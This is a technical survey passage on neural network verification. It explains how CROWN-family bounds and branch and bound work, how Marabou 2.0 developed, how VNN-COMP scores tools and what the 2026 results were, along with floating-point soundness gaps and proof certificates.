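A second line of work kept DeepPoly's kind of bound and looked for better lower edges. CROWN also passes linear bounds backwards through the layers, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, list it together with DeepPoly as a single entry in their results. Its lower bound on a ReLU can be any line a ≥ αs with a slope α between 0 and 1. For the example, this gives

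y ≥ αs − 3(s + 4)/8 = (α − 3/8)s − 1.5.

The worst value of s is 4 or −4, depending on the sign of α − 3/8. A slope of α = 0 gives y ≥ −3, and α = 1 gives y ≥ −4. With α = 3/8, s cancels and the bound is y ≥ −1.5, the same as the bound from the linear program based on the triangles.

α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete*, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, meaning that it repeatedly changes each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early can cost accuracy but never soundness. The calculations run well on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple operations at once, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to adapt to them. Wang and colleagues put CROWN's speed advantage over a linear-programming verifier at up to a few orders of magnitude. But even the best slope leaves the example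 undecided, since −1.5 is below −1.

### Putting quick bounds inside a search

An incomplete method becomes more accurate as the region shrinks, so it can serve as the bounding step in branch and bound. ReluVal and Neurify used this approach before the CROWN tools did. ReluVal tracks intervals written in terms of the inputs and, when these are inconclusive, halves the range of the input that most affects the output. Urban and Miné report that ReluVal verified the ACAS Xu networks 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. Neurify approximates the ReLUs more closely and splits on them, which made it about 20 times faster than ReluVal.

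In the example, one split on the sign of s is enough to prove that y > −1. If s ≥ 0, then a = s, and the input of b lies between −1 and 3, so the triangle's upper edge becomes b ≤ 3s/4. This gives y ≥ s/4 ≥ 0. If s < 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0. Without the split, the same kind of bound could not prove the property for the whole region.

Using the condition s ≥ 0 in a program takes more care than this calculation suggests. CROWN's final minimisation uses the range of each input, but a split on a hidden ReLU is a condition on a combination of inputs, which the minimisation cannot include. Suppose CROWN replaces a with s but keeps the old bound on b. It then gets y ≥ 5s/8 − 1.5. Because the minimisation still allows s to be as low as −4, this gives only y ≥ −4, which is worse than the bound before the split.

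β-CROWN adds the missing condition with one number, β, for each split ReLU. Since s ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βs from the bound can only lower it, so for any β ≥ 0

y ≥ 5s/8 − 1.5 − βs.

With β = 5/8, s cancels and the bound rises from −4 to −1.5. The same method improves the bounds inside the network. Applied to the input of b, it raises the lower bound on s − 1 from −5 to −1, which gives the smaller triangle used above. With that triangle, y ≥ s/4 − βs, and β = 1/4 gives y ≥ 0. For the case s < 0, β-CROWN adds βs instead of subtracting it. It adjusts each β by gradient ascent along with the slopes, and again any allowed values give a sound bound.

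Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed bounds inside the network, the best αs and βs give the same result as the linear program with the split conditions. β-CROWN can also tighten those inner bounds as it optimises. The linear programs in earlier verifiers kept them fixed, so β-CROWN's final bound is often tighter than theirs.

The βs also settle whether the search is complete. Plain CROWN inside branch and bound is not, because it can get stuck on impossible cases. Suppose that the search reaches the case where a is inactive and b is active, which would require s < 0 and s ≥ 1. CROWN sets a = 0 and b = s − 1, so y = 1 − s, and lets s go up to 4. This gives y ≥ −3, and no ReLU is left to split. Earlier tools had to call a linear-programming solver to notice the contradiction. β-CROWN uses one β for each condition:

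y ≥ 1 − s + β₁s − β₂(s − 1).

If β₁ = 1 + β₂, then s cancels and the bound is 1 + β₂, which can grow without limit. This can happen only when the case has no valid inputs, so the verifier can discard it. When every ReLU is fixed and the case is possible, the best βs give the exact minimum. The search therefore always ends in a proof or a violation, even though each bound comes from a method that is incomplete on its own.

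### The speed of the combined verifier

The α,β-CROWN tool is built on this algorithm. It runs branch and bound on the GPU, with many cases in each batch. To choose which ReLU to split, it can use the BaBSR estimates or a newer rule called FSB, which tests BaBSR's best few candidates by computing the bounds for each.

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with ten earlier complete verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table shows the average time and the share of timeouts for some of these verifiers. MIPplanet is Bunel and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, and BaDNB is another GPU tool that uses FSB.

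| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| MIPplanet | 2,850 s, 68% | 2,418 s, 46% | 2,302 s, 40% |
| ERAN | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 11 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6 s, 0% |
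| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 6 s, 0% |

The times for the other tools come from their developers or from a 2020 competition report, so hardware differences account for part of the gap. The two BaBSR rows are still informative because they share a splitting rule. On the base network, the version with linear programs examined about 1,000 cases per property on average, while β-CROWN examined about 510,000 in a tenth of the time. β-CROWN succeeded by processing each case so quickly that it could examine hundreds of times more, whereas Bunel and colleagues' first tools had improved by needing fewer cases. Reluplex was not among the ten verifiers.

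The combined verifier can also stop early and work as an incomplete one, because at any point in the search the lowest bound among the current cases is a valid bound for the whole region. On a small convolutional digit network, CROWN and DeepPoly proved 15.8% of 1,000 images robust and kPoly proved 34.7%. β-CROWN proved 72.7%, taking an average of seven seconds per image, and an attack showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, however, β-CROWN proved only 46.5% of 200 images robust, while the attack put the upper limit at 65%, so almost a fifth of the images remained undecided.

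## How do the tools compare now, and what did Reluplex leave behind?

When Wang and colleagues left Reluplex out of their 2021 comparison, its developers had already moved on to Marabou, which they introduced in 2019. Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of the Reluplex procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much the tool has changed since then.

### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

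Marabou 2.0 is still an SMT solver built on simplex, and like Reluplex it splits on ReLUs only when it has to. But Reluplex repaired violated ReLUs one at a time, while Marabou by default uses a new procedure, DeepSoI, which adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. For a ReLU with input b and output f, where f is at least 0 and at least b, the violation can be measured as the smaller of f and f − b, which is 0 exactly when f = max(0, b). The search for a lower total is partly random. When Marabou has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure.

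Marabou 2.0 also made splits faster. For each ReLU with input b and output f, it adds a variable a = f − b, which must be at least 0. Lowering the upper bound of a to 0 makes the ReLU active, and lowering the upper bound of f to 0 makes it inactive. A split therefore only changes a bound and doesn't add an equation. This cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

Other parts of Marabou came from rival tools. At every new search state, it computes DeepPoly/CROWN bounds and uses them to fix ReLUs as active or inactive. It can also tighten bounds with linear or mixed-integer programs, as MIPVerify does, or give the whole query to Gurobi. In a test on 745 queries from practical applications, with one processor core and no outside solver, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from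 604 MB to 57 MB.

Marabou accepts a wider range of queries than most of its competitors, and researchers have used it beyond image classifiers. One group checked Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, to see whether users could get a job run earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this was impossible for most of the job profiles examined, but found exceptions. Another group used it to find endless loops in a navigation robot's behaviour, and later observed such loops in the real world.

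### How VNN-COMP scores the tools

Most of the comparisons so far mixed different computers, solvers and time limits. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, removes many of those differences. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with or without a GPU. Teams may tune their tools, but they must choose the settings before the final test sets become public (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*).

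*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current scoring. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. A timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion, with a minimum of 0. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025, tools have had to answer within the time limit but have earned no bonus for speed.

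The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly claims to have proved a property is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Twelve teams entered in 2021, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). α,β-CROWN won the VNN-COMP (2021) award for the highest score. Marabou came second overall in 2023 and scored highest among the tools that ran without a GPU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 order as α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Marabou did not enter that year.

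### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools from eleven teams entered in 2026. The regular track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks, and the maximum score was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
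| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Bak also co-wrote the competition report. Vibecheck combines mostly published techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes and branch and bound on the GPU. Its developers describe only the last of these as "maybe new". In its first year it finished within 3% of α,β-CROWN, which suggests that building a competitive verifier no longer takes years of programming, at least for people who know the field well.

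PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, computes bounds with zonotopes, as AI2 did, and adds branch and bound. SuperSimple has no such search. It tries to find a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and leaves the query unsolved if both fail. It still solved 46% of the competition's queries, so many of them do not need a complete verifier.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is the entrant that most openly follows the SMT design. It assigns ReLU states, learns clauses from conflicts as Planet does, and uses a relaxation to check whether the states chosen so far are possible. The organisers penalised 94 of its answers, 86 of them on safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers. They count wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples together, so the figure does not show how many false proofs NeuralSAT produced, if any. If those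 94 answers had scored zero instead of being penalised, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, but the organisers tightened their counterexample checks between the two competitions, which may explain part of its fall from second place to fourth.

α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that its own team had proposed, and lost first place there as a result. Its lowest score, 61.5, came on a set of 200 queries about vision transformers, where it solved 123 and a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. The team that built the vision transformer benchmark had filtered out most queries with counterexamples and warned that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten penalised answers elsewhere, so its perfect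 score deserves some caution.

Marabou, ERAN, Planet and MIPVerify did not enter in 2026, so the results do not show how they compare with these tools. Entrants did use some of their methods, however. For example, α,β-CROWN combines MIPVerify's encoding with its own bounds on smaller networks.

### ACAS Xu nine years later

The 45 ACAS Xu networks are still one of the benchmarks. The 2026 set has 186 queries, which cover properties 1 to 4 on every network and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex had settled 166 of its 171 queries.

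The report's table of individual run times appears to list the properties in order, so the tools can be roughly compared. The Reluplex times below are totals over all the networks it settled, while the Vibecheck times are for the network that took it longest.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved in 110 hours, 4 timeouts | 45 proved, at most 5.4 s each |
| 2 | 35 violated, 1 proved, in 23 hours | 39 violated, 6 proved, at most 18.1 s each |
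| 3 | 42 proved in 7.8 hours | 42 proved, 3 violated, at most 5.9 s each |
| 5 | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 5.9 s |
| 6 | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 8.4 s |
| 7 | Timeout | Violated, found in 1.5 s |
| 8 | Violated, found in 11 hours | Violated, found in 1.3 s |

Reluplex could not settle property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in just 0.37 seconds, so the property is false. The results for property 3 are consistent with those from 2017. Reluplex proved the property on 42 networks, and the three networks it had not tested violate it.

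The hardware differs greatly. Vibecheck ran on 32 virtual processors and a GPU, while Reluplex used no GPU. The 2026 times also leave out each tool's start-up time. But hardware cannot explain the whole gap. The tool nnenum, running on 64 virtual processors without a GPU, also found all 139 proofs, though it gave one wrong answer elsewhere in the set. It proved property 6 in 36 seconds, which is at most about 39 minutes of processor time, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex.

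About half of the benchmark is now easy, since SuperSimple solved 92 of the 186 queries without any search. The networks are still useful for building harder tests. The Relusplitter benchmark contains versions of ACAS Xu and other networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The 2026 extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for, added two ACAS Xu variants, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", with 50 queries each. On the isomorphic set, α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38. All 50 properties in the monotonic set are false, and four tools found counterexamples to all of them.

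### Other traces of Reluplex

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, using components inspired by the Reluplex paper's proof that verification is NP-hard. The organisers know in advance which half of the formulas are satisfiable, so they can catch false proofs directly. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark.

The competition's file format for properties, VNN-LIB, also has roots in SMT solving, since version 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. As in Reluplex, a query describes a violation of the property. This similarity does not necessarily come from Reluplex, because Pulina and Tacchella, who helped develop the format, had used SMT solvers on neural networks years before Reluplex. Version 2.0, released in 2026, adds a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks.

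In 2024 Barrett, Dill, Julian, Katz and Kochenderfer received the CAV Award, which the Computer-Aided Verification conference gives each year for fundamental contributions at least five years old. The citation credits Reluplex with having "successfully applied computer-aided verification techniques to real-world deep neural networks" and doesn't mention speed or scale.

### What is still hard

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make robustness easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. About 5% of the 60,000 queries (2,994) timed out at the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

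The timeouts were unevenly distributed. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one wider than the other, illustrate the problem:

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The verifier's results don't settle which network is more robust. The standard network appears to be, but if every undecided image were in fact robust, its share of robust images would rise to 72.6% and the wide network's to 74.6%. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 queries of varying difficulty from the six networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

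A large network is not necessarily hard to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a VGG16 image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with at most 1.8 million parameters, most of which are restricted to 1 or −1, it found 36 counterexamples but left the other nine queries unsolved, and no tool proved any property.

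### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Verifiers usually prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers. A computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the rest. Suppose a network computes

y = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴

for x between 0.6 and 1. With real numbers, y equals x, so y is always above 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the gap between 2²⁴ and the next larger number is 2. The sum x + 2²⁴ is therefore rounded back to 2²⁴, and the network outputs 0. The proof is correct, but the running network violates the property.

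The order of operations matters too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that in 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that performs many additions in parallel may change their order between runs, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input. Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but a small error is enough to change the answer when an output lies close to the limit.

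The rounding inside Reluplex is a separate problem, because it could make the proof itself wrong. Exact arithmetic would avoid that error, but the proof would still be about the real-number network. Szász and colleagues found that none of the verifiers they tested can guarantee how a deployed network behaves, even when the verifier's own calculations allow for rounding.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie within its limits, with no tolerance. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof.

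### Proofs that another program can check

Reluplex gave users no way to check an UNSAT answer. Marabou can now produce a certificate for one, based on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. If a set of linear equations has no solution within the bounds on its variables, some weighted sum of the equations makes the contradiction obvious, and the certificate records the weights.

The two-ReLU example from the Reluplex paper shows how this works. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is y = f₁ + f₂. Suppose the query is whether y can reach 1.5. The first ReLU is always active and the second always inactive, so f₁ = b₁ and f₂ = 0. The relevant equations are

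y − f₁ − f₂ = 0, f₁ − b₁ = 0, b₁ − x = 0.

Adding them gives y − f₂ − x = 0. But y is at least 1.5, f₂ is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5. The certificate needs only the weights 1, 1 and 1, and a checker can confirm the contradiction without running simplex. If Marabou has to split, the certificate becomes a tree with one such contradiction at the end of every branch. It also includes the bounds that Marabou derived from the ReLUs, each with a justification.

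Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, the first for this benchmark. The queries were probably properties 1 to 4 on each of the 45 networks, which would make 180. If so, only 135 of them could have certificates, because a certificate requires that the property holds, and the 2026 results show that it holds in 135 cases. The proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. Wu and colleagues describe the extra running time as mild, but proof production did not yet work with some of Marabou's features, including its parallel mode. A certificate also guards only against errors in the verifier, and it still applies to the network in real-number arithmetic.

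Such proofs can be very large, partly because a verifier derives many facts that turn out to be unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) trace which facts the final contradictions depend on and delete the others, then look for remaining dependencies that can also be removed. Their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but added 7–20% to verification time. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.
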